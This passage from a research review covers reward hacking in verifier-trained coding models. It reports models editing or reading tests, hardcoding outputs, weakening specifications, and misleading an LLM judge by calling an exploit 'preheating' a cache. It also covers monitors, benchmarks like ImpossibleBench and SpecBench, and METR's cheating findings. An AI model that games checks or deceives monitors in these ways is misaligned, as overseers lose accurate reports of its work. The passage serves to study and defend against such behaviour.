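In most of the loops described so far, the model's weights stayed fixed, so a shortcut that passed the verifier affected only one task. Developers can also train a model on the verifier's verdicts. Each accepted candidate then changes the model's weights, so a shortcut that passes once becomes more likely to appear in later tasks.

### How an accepted shortcut spreads

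In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training method adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the verifier supplies the reward, nobody has to write sample answers or grade attempts by hand. The studies in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

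A = (r − μ) / σ

The update makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a Dafny postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, but the task calls for a difficult calculation. Of the model's eight attempts, seven try the calculation and fail verification, and one returns 0 and passes. With rewards of 1 for the pass and 0 for the rest, A is about 2.65 for "return 0" and −0.38 for each of the others. The update therefore makes returning 0 more likely and the real attempts less likely, including any that were nearly right. Once all eight attempts return 0, their rewards are equal, so every A is zero and the task's rewards no longer change the model.

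A genuine solution would have had the same A as the shortcut if it had also passed. Which of the two spreads depends largely on how often each one passes, so shortcuts are most likely to spread on tasks the model rarely solves. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that exploits emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 256 Python repositories whose tests had known weaknesses. In some, the model could edit the tests, and in others it could read the expected answers from a file. They counted an attempt as an exploit if it passed the tests used for the reward but failed a separate check of correctness. Exploits were rare for the first 50 training steps. Averaged over ten steps, they reached 20% of attempts at step 72 and 66% in the last ten of the 160 steps.

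The model also used exploits on 120 tasks that it had not trained on and that still had such weaknesses. Exploits on these tasks rose from 0% of attempts before training to 83% afterwards, while correct solutions barely changed, from 9.1% to 9.5%. The experiment doesn't show how soon a model would discover exploits by itself, because the researchers had first fine-tuned this one on 11,000 examples, 3,000 of which contained exploits.

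Repairing the tests later did not undo the training. Lu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to exploit its tests and trained it for another 80 steps while repairing them. The exploit rate on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. On the held-out tasks, where the weaknesses remained, 85.7% of the model's attempts were still exploits after the 80 steps.

### Specifications that grow weaker

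A model can also learn to write specifications that are easy to prove. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to existing Dafny programs. It started with 3,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded valid syntax and passing the Dafny verifier.

Under these rewards, Dafny accepted more and more of the output, but the specifications grew weaker. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead. This is the easiest way to earn the reward, because Dafny can reject the output over any clause the model adds.

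As a remedy, Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Write pre and post for the reference's conditions, and pre′ and post′ for the model's. Dafny must prove two implications:

pre ⇒ pre′

pre ⇒ (post′ ⇒ post)

The model's specification must cover every input that the reference covers, and on those inputs its postcondition must guarantee everything the reference guarantees. For example, the reference postcondition for a program that returns the maximum r of two integers a and b might be "r ≥ a and r ≥ b". If the model writes only "true" as its postcondition, a correct program still passes ordinary verification, but the specification fails the second requirement because "true" doesn't imply that r is at least a. If the model adds "r = a or r = b" to the reference postcondition, the specification meets both requirements. A postcondition that is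 always false would also meet both, but Dafny's ordinary check rejects it because no program that finishes can satisfy it.

The new reward stopped the decline in quality, though Dafny accepted a slightly smaller share of the output. The final version also used two adjustments to keep the model's attempts varied. The largest model wrote a specification at least as strong as the reference for 7.7% of 300 harder programs that combine several functions, up from 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

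However, this remedy works only where the reference is strong, because the model can earn the full reward by matching a weak one. In the maximum example, copying "r ≥ a and r ≥ b" is enough, even though this specification also allows |a| + |b|. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and the automatic filter kept those that Dafny could verify, but this check doesn't detect weak specifications. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on a reference but point out that their models sometimes wrote stronger specifications, though the reward doesn't encourage this.

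### Testing specifications on wrong outputs

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a specification by the number of wrong outputs it rejects, instead of comparing it with a reference. Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program. The system runs the program on these inputs to get the real outputs, and the language model suggests plausible wrong ones. Because the programs are deterministic, any output that differs from the real one is wrong.

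One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. The weak specification below applies only to nonempty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one applies to all lists and also requires the result to be an element if the list isn't empty.

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
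|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Dafny can prove that the program meets both specifications, but the first rejects one altered output and the second rejects three. A model trained on this score can still raise it by adding the missing rule for empty lists.

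The reward has four stages: 0.05 for output that contains usable Dafny code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if Dafny verifies it, and up to 0.50 for the share of altered outputs rejected. A candidate that fails a stage gets nothing from later ones. The total is zero if the model changes the program or adds an "assume" statement, as in the Verus examples. It is also zero for empty specifications such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Without this rule, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20.

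The rule against empty specifications may be easy to avoid, since a model could write "m = m" instead of "true". If the filter missed this, the candidate would still earn 0.50, but the altered outputs in the last stage would keep it from earning more.

The program findItem, which searches a list for a name and returns true or false, shows how this reward differs from the comparison with a reference. The reference specification required a matching item to exist whenever the program returned true, but it placed no condition on an answer of false, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference rejected two of the system's eight altered outputs for findItem. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added a condition about the first item only. Its specification earned full reward because it was stronger than the reference, but it rejected only five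 of the altered outputs. The model trained on altered outputs wrote a specification that required the program to return true exactly when some item in the list matched, and this specification rejected all eight.

On 232 held-out programs, Huang and colleagues' largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rejected an average of 24.3% of the altered outputs, compared with 18.2% before reinforcement learning and 17.6% after training with the reference-based reward. Dafny accepted 10.4% of the model's attempts, up from about 5.4%. Stronger specifications can make a whole program easier to verify, because Dafny checks a function call against the function's specification, not its code.

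The researchers also trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, with parts of the reward removed. Without the altered outputs, the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and Dafny accepted fewer specifications. Without the verification stage, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but Dafny accepted fewer attempts than before reinforcement learning. Here the score can be gamed in a different way, with a specification that no output can satisfy. Such a specification rejects every wrong output, and only the verification stage detects that it also rejects correct ones.

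The same problem affects the main results, because the rejection rate includes specifications that Dafny did not accept. For the smaller model, Dafny accepted only 4.4% of attempts with the full reward, so most of the 22.2% must come from unverified output. Some of those specifications may be correct but unproved, and others may be wrong.

Training on altered outputs no longer requires a strong reference, but the reward depends on the program being correct. If a program meant to return the maximum returns the minimum instead, the system will treat the minimum as the real output. It may also use the true maximum as an altered output for the specification to reject. Huang and colleagues state that they measure how closely a specification describes the program, not the intent behind it. Each program also has only about 12 altered outputs, compared with about 2,600 wrong outputs for the median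 problem in the Post2Exe tests.

### Constants and leaked answers

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model on the opposite task, writing a program for a given Dafny specification. The tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny and came from the same benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues as the flawed sorting specification. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made eight attempts at each of 618 training tasks. An attempt received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received no reward if it changed the specification or used a blocked command such as "assume false".

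The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. Because the reward includes partial credit, this average implies that Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs at that point. By step 500, the reward on training tasks had reached 0.752, but the held-out reward had fallen to 0.539, a sign of overfitting.

Tan then looked at programs the model had written for five of the held-out tasks. One task, "Cowbell Packing", had a postcondition that required only a result of at least 0. The model wrote:

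```
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For another task, about the area of a farm, the specification defined a function that calculates a·b − a − b + 1 and required the program to return the same value. The model's program just called that function.

Only the first program is a false acceptance for someone who wants the task solved. The second may give the right answer on every input, and calling the function would be fine in ordinary use. But calling it during training defeats the purpose, which was to teach the model to work out the calculation itself.

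Tan reports no overall frequency for either shortcut. The system logged only five held-out tasks at each checkpoint, far too few to estimate what share of the 53% to 58% was genuine. The logged programs became short early in training and changed little after that. This is consistent with a model settling on a few templates, but also with one that had found short, correct answers, so the example programs are better evidence of the shortcuts than the length curves are.

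### Filtering out weak specifications

To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the full benchmark on whether the specification matched the description, how much of the answer the specification revealed, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. Exploitable tasks may have been common, but the filter also removed some tasks just for being easy.

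After filtering, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 at step 150. The training reward fell too, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Tan reports the final figure in the abstract as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but the reward also includes 0.1 for each program that only compiles, so a model whose programs nearly all compiled but never passed Dafny would score about the same.

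Part of the difficulty comes from GRPO itself, which learns from a task only if the attempts receive different rewards. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, a group of K attempts has mixed results with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With eight attempts, this probability is about 99% when p is 50% but only 8% when p is 1%. Filtering removed many tasks that the model could pass by a shortcut, but the remaining tasks often gave it nothing to learn from. The two runs also differed in their sources and answer format, so we can't attribute the whole difference in reward to better specifications.

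In a third run, the model had up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. Training raised the share of held-out tasks it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. This run isn't fairly comparable with the filtered run because it used a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and a different reward. The error messages led to few repairs. Of 90 logged successes on held-out tasks, 87 came at the first attempt. When the first attempt failed during training, the model went on to submit empty or nearly empty answers in about half the cases.

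Filtering closes the gap for the tasks it correctly removes. The rest depends on a language model's judgment of whether a specification matches its description, and that judgment is sometimes wrong. Tan also chose to allow some leakage to leave room for errors in the specifications.

### A shortcut that passes two sample tests

Test suites create the same incentive when they cover too few inputs. One of Lu and colleagues' tasks asks for

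max gcd(a xor b, a and b), for b from 1 to a − 1

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, and "xor" and "and" compare the binary digits of a and b. At each position, "xor" gives 1 if the digits differ, and "and" gives 1 if both are 1.

The visible tests use a = 3 and a = 7, and the right answer to both is 1. During training, the model began to return 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, a group that includes 3, 7, 15 and 31. To see why this is wrong, consider the number 15:

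1. In binary, 15 is 1111. Taking "xor" with b turns every 1 in b into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, which gives 15 − b.
2. Since every digit of 15 is 1, "15 and b" is just b.
3. The task therefore asks for the largest gcd(15 − b, b). This equals gcd(15, b), because any number that divides both b and 15 − b also divides their sum.
4. The largest divisor of 15 below 15 itself is 5, so the right answer is 5, reached for example at b = 5.

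The same reasoning applies to every number of this form, so the answer is 1 only when the number is prime. Both visible tests happen to use primes. Adding 31 or 127 would not have exposed the shortcut, because they are prime too.

Lu and colleagues' method looks for such shortcuts during training. When several of the model's programs pass the visible tests, the system runs them on five new inputs. If their outputs differ, a second language model writes more tests, and a reference solution supplies the expected answers. The system adopts a change only if the task description stays the same, the suspected exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass. The program that revealed the problem keeps its reward, so the model gains nothing at that step by disguising a shortcut. The same program fails once the new tests are in place.

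The researchers tested this on 32 tasks with only two or three visible tests each. The model could not edit the tests or read stored answers. Over 60 training steps, the system added tests 88 times. The share of attempts that passed the visible tests but were wrong fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. These figures include ordinary bugs that the visible tests missed, so the share of deliberate-looking shortcuts like "return 1" is unknown.

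The additional tests did not measurably improve the model's ability to solve other problems. On held-out tasks, 13.0% of attempts were correct after training without the tests and 13.9% after training with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The tests made the reward more accurate, but 60 training steps on 32 tasks may have been too few for the model to learn much.

This remedy closes the gap on the inputs it adds if the reference solution is right. The system also checks some unanimous answers against the task description, in case all the programs share a mistake. In the gcd task, the remedy would help if even one of the model's programs gave the right answer for 15.

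### Penalizing, discarding or repairing

Developers could also keep the weak tests and act on the suspicious attempts. Lu and colleagues compared these approaches on the 256 repositories from their first experiment. The table shows the share of exploits during training and on the 120 held-out tasks, and the share of those tasks the model solved correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Exploits in training | Exploits on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved |
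|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| No reward, judged from reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| No reward, judged from code alone | 0.3% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| No reward, judged by running the code | 0.1% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Leave the attempt out of the update | 0.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the tests | 0.1% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

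Penalizing exploits failed when the judge, another language model, could read the reasoning and comments of the model being trained. That model learned to mislead the judge by describing its exploits as routine engineering. In one case, it loaded the stored test answers and called this "preheating" a cache. After training step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of exploits.

A judge that saw only the code worked much better, but it wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. Removing whole tasks was worse than doing nothing, because false alarms eventually eliminated all but five of the 256 tasks.

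Four of the approaches almost eliminated exploits, so the case for repairing the tests depends on the last column. There, repairing the tests has a lead of 6.7 percentage points over leaving out suspicious attempts (p = 0.043). But the researchers trained only one model with each approach, and the p-value doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. The comparison is good evidence that some of these approaches prevent exploits, but weaker evidence that repairing the tests is the best one.

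### Partial credit for passing the feedback test

When a coding agent fixes a bug, it often has no test for the requested behavior and must write one. If it misunderstands the bug report, the test and the fix may contain the same mistake. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives these jobs to two agents. One writes a test from the report without seeing any fix, and the other revises the code until it passes the test, which it is not allowed to change. The researchers trained the agents separately, both starting from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B.

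The repair agent's reward distinguishes between passing the feedback test and passing the full official tests:

| Result of the final fix | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid, for example because it changes a test | 0 |
| Fails the feedback test | 0.1 |
| Passes the feedback test but fails the official tests | 0.2 |
| Passes both after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both at the first attempt | 1.5 |

A fix that passes only the feedback test gets a slightly higher reward than one that fails it, but a much lower reward than a fix that also passes the official tests. This encourages the model to use the feedback without making the feedback test the main goal.

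The scheme works well if the feedback test comes from the official suite, as it did in the main training run. If a language model writes the test, a correct fix may fail it and earn only 0.1. A wrong fix that passes the faulty test earns 0.2, so the reward slightly favors following the test over solving the problem.

Faulty tests can also do harm without any training. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects, the untrained repair agent solved 61.2% of tasks without a feedback test. It solved 57.3% with tests written by the untrained test agent and 65.3% with tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

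Tao and colleagues trained the test agent with rewards for tests that fail on the original code, pass on the known repair, and distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones. The share of its tests that met the first two criteria rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. Together, the two trained agents solved 72.6% of the tasks. The trained repair agent solved 68.3% without a feedback test, so most of the improvement over the original 61.2% came from better first attempts.

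Replacing the official feedback test with generated tests during the repair agent's training lowered the final result only from 72.6% to 70.9%. The drop was probably small because both versions still gave the large rewards only to fixes that passed the official tests. A developer without official tests couldn't offer those rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a model would do if generated tests were its only source of reward.

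## Coding agents working against visible tests

Most coding agents work with a test suite instead of a formal verifier, so their counterexamples are failing tests. The tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, and agents can often read them, which makes it easier to pass them without doing the task.

The problem is older than language models. Early program-repair tools changed a faulty program until it passed its tests. The developers of one such tool, GenProg, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2 of them. Some of the tests had checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. When Qi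 and colleagues strengthened the tests and reran the failed cases, GenProg found no patches. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used held-out tests to check repairs of small student programs. The median GenProg patch passed every test used to build it but only 75% of the held-out ones. The students' own fixes also overfit. Test suites with better coverage led to better patches.

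### Single features and their combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that write whole systems. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written description, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests, which average 93 per task, combine those features.

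In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The task description states that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both suites, so the held-out tests are fair in principle.

The measure is the difference between the two pass rates for a program c:

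Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_held-out(c)

Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as a program's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the held-out ones. A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests has a gap of 65 percentage points. A program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't by itself show that a program works.

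SpecBench tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several models from Chinese companies. Each agent used three search strategies. Linear keeps revising one program. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best score on the visible tests. AIDE, which comes from the same company as SpecBench, explores several branches and builds on the most promising version.

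In most settings the visible scores were close to the maximum, while the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two under every strategy. AIDE gave Codex its best held-out results but gave OpenCode its largest gap, so no strategy was reliably better. More search steps didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

### Why the gap grows with program length

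The gap was larger on longer tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length alone predicts the gap poorly, with an R² of 0.21.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing number of ways features can interact. That is plausible, but the tests also become much sparser. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The programming language also changes, since most of the short tasks use Python and all the long ones use C or Go. The experiment can't separate these explanations. That would require long tasks with as many visible tests per feature as the short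 ones.

An earlier study by the same group, reprinted in the paper's appendix, found a similar trend over time. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed, and the hidden score was the training speed of a complete AI model that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap is probably not due to gaming, because speeding up one small part of a large computation may not noticeably speed up the whole.

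The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of gaming. In the best settings, this lowered the gaming rate on the graphics tasks from 78.5% to about 60%. On a second set of tasks, one of those settings raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Gaming or failure to integrate

Some of SpecBench's gap is clearly due to gaming. On the C compiler task, Codex produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded the real compiler because it ranks programs by their visible scores, so the search rule was partly responsible for the result.

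The database programs failed in a more ordinary way. Agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns a query was using. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find a column that came from a joined table. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. This is a bug by the definition used here, and Zhao and colleagues also write that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. The full 65-point difference still counts toward the reward hacking gap.

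Inspection of the programs showed that deliberate exploits were rare, while poor integration and missed edge cases were much more common. The classification counts programs, so it doesn't show how much each kind of failure adds to the average gap, but ordinary failure probably accounts for most of it. Weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but worse on the held-out tests, as we would expect if the gap mainly reflects the difficulty of building a coherent system.

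Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite had mixed effects. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. Extra tests had reduced false acceptance in Lu and colleagues' training runs, and probing after success had exposed over-broad regexes, but those programs were small, and failing tests help little when an agent can't make the features work together.

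A compiler built outside SpecBench makes the benchmark's gap between visible and held-out scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, using a large public test suite for the GCC compiler. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for AIDE's agents on the same task was 55 points. Almost all of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected.

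Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too. But nobody developed the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so the compiler's gap can't come from gaming them. The held-out suite for this task also tests more than combinations of features. Of its 299 tests, 61 use invalid programs, and a compiler that accepted all of those would lose about 20 points even if it handled every valid program correctly. Another 150 come from the same GCC suite that guided the compiler's development, so 83.3% probably overstates the compiler's ability.

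### Tests that contradict the request

A cleaner way to detect gaming is to use tests that a correct program cannot pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written request. In one task, a function counts the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes the suite must have departed from the request.

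The researchers made two versions of each task. In the one-off version, one expected value in the tests is wrong. In the conflicting version, an added test contradicts an existing one. The tasks came from 103 programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. In the main experiments, the researchers told the model not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. The pass rate therefore measures how often the model cheats, and the ideal rate is zero.

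GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Models edited the tests, wrote special code for the tested case, or changed how the program compared or stored values so that contradictory checks both passed. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

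In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because stronger models are better at both building working systems and getting around tests, and models can pass ImpossibleBench's tests only by getting around them. The newest model in ImpossibleBench is GPT-5, so the study's cheating rates don't show how often current models cheat.

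The models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Lu and colleagues found the reverse during training, where exploits emerged faster on hard tasks. The difference may arise because easy training tasks give the model many honest successes to learn from instead of exploits, whereas no honest solution can pass in ImpossibleBench. Code that is easy to understand may also be easier to alter to fit the tests.

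These rates don't measure how often agents game ordinary tests, which usually agree with the request. Some passes may also come from misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept behavior that the request had called outdated and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task, but the result is a false acceptance in either case.

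### Repeated submissions, prompt wording and test access

ImpossibleBench also measures the effect of feedback when the counterexample is wrong. The agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. The study has no baseline of fresh attempts without feedback, so the extra tries alone might explain part of both increases.

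Whether feedback is worth using depends on how many tests are faulty. Suppose a share q of tasks has contradictory tests and the extra successes on the other tasks are genuine. Feedback then adds about 3(1 − q) correct programs and 5q wrong ones per hundred tasks. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, feedback is worth using when q is below 37.5%. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 6%.

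Prompt wording and a way to stop made much larger differences. The table gives GPT-5's cheating rates on tasks with conflicting tests.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and request human help | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the contest problems even when the prompt didn't tell them to pass the tests. Conflicting instructions therefore can't fully explain the cheating under the loosest prompt, which told the model both to follow the request and to pass all the tests. The strict prompt lowered o3's rate only to 33%. On SWE-bench, it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate from 55% to 50%, and the option to stop also reduced that model's cheating much less than GPT-5's. A developer would therefore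 have to test a prompt on the particular model and kind of task.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only was a useful compromise because it restored the honest success rate and stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still write code that recognized particular tests.

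Language models that reviewed the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Agents working in larger codebases apparently have more room to make changes that look reasonable but violate the request.

### Shortcuts on ordinary coding tasks

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, studied Qwen-Turbo's attempts at a normal task, fixing bugs in real software repositories. An automated review searched the record of each attempt, including commands and edits, for behavior that could lead to a pass without proper debugging. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

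| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the fix to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix from an outside source | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
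| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

An attempt can show more than one of these behaviors, so the shares can't be added up. Some of the behavior may be innocent, since human developers also read a project's history when they fix bugs.

Most of these behaviors were associated with below-average pass rates, and only the two that brought in an existing answer were associated with above-average ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the below-average rates to their earlier work on the environment, such as removing later versions of the code that contained the fix. But agents may also turn to shortcuts when they are already failing, and the table can't distinguish this from shortcuts that don't work.

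The team then trained another version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that penalized suspicious behavior. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network use and file edits against a list of patterns, which the team kept extending as the model found new shortcuts. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
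|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious behavior | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behavior | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the test results would choose the model trained without the monitor, although it had far fewer clean passes. However, the same monitor both penalized the other model in training and judged the final results. Any shortcut missing from its list counts as a clean pass, so the true improvement could be smaller. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to mislead a judge that read its reasoning. A judge that reads a record of commands and file edits is harder to mislead, but only a separate check of the fixes could show that the clean passes are correct.

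### One model with three time horizons

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. The research organization METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed methods. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

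The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work that a user would reject. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

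METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

All three estimates would still count any undetected cheating as success. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, which fits the ImpossibleBench results. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better estimate, because it would show which of those tasks the model can solve without cheating.

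### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

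The most common flaw, in 49 problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26 problems, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't mention. For example, one original code change fixed three separate issues in a mathematical function. The benchmark's description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

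The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. The Decoder mistakenly reported the 59.4% as a share of all tasks. It also pointed out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals do well. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's recommendation, but anyone can check the two published examples against the public tests.

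The audit selected problems that a model often failed, which are the most likely to have tests that reject correct programs. Tests that accept wrong programs would mostly belong to problems that models pass, so the audit provides little evidence about false acceptance. The flaws also make scores on this benchmark harder to interpret, including the 72.6% that Tao and colleagues' trained agents achieved.

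GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. As in ImpossibleBench, passing was evidence that the model had done something other than follow the description. The pass is a misleading measure of skill, but here it isn't a false acceptance, because the resulting program may be exactly what the user wants.

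When an agent can see a flawed test, the harm depends on the flaw. If the test requires an unexpected function name, the agent can usually adopt the name without harm. If it requires behavior that nobody requested, the agent may add unwanted features. If the expected value is wrong, the agent can pass only by violating the request. An agent that can dispute a test, as with the option to stop in ImpossibleBench, does not have to comply with it.

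During training, a test that rejects correct programs penalizes the model for good work. Wang and colleagues found that the tasks their model never solved included a much larger share of poor tasks, so a low success rate may be due to a bad test as well as a hard problem. They built a language-model judge that explores the repository and checks whether the tests match the request. Its best version had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81% on this check against human labels. Training on tasks the judge approved improved results on two versions of SWE-bench but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.
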